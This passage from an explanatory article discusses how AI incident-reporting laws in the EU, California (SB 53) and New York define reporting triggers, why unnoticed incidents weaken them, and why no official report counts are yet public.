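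An early trigger can still be clear. It is often easier to establish whether somebody copied a model's weights without permission than whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. The five-day rule in the EU code is early and fairly clear, and so is the list of events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate even if nobody was injured. Lawmakers would have to anticipate each event on such a list, so they might still need a broader clause for events they didn't foresee.

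Either kind of trigger fails if the developer doesn't notice the event. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors missed 38.3% of incidents, which people reported instead. A law that starts the reporting deadline when a developer "becomes aware" of an incident gives the developer little reason to improve its monitoring, unless another rule requires it.

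### What companies have reported so far

No official count of reports seems to be public under any of these laws. The EU's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. California's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

The anonymised totals in these summaries will be hard to interpret on their own. If California announces that it received no reports in 2026, developers may have had no dangerous failures, or they may have had several that injured nobody. Separate totals for each of the four clauses would help, and the state could calculate them easily because developers must explain why each incident qualifies. Even those totals wouldn't include weight thefts that had not yet hurt anyone.
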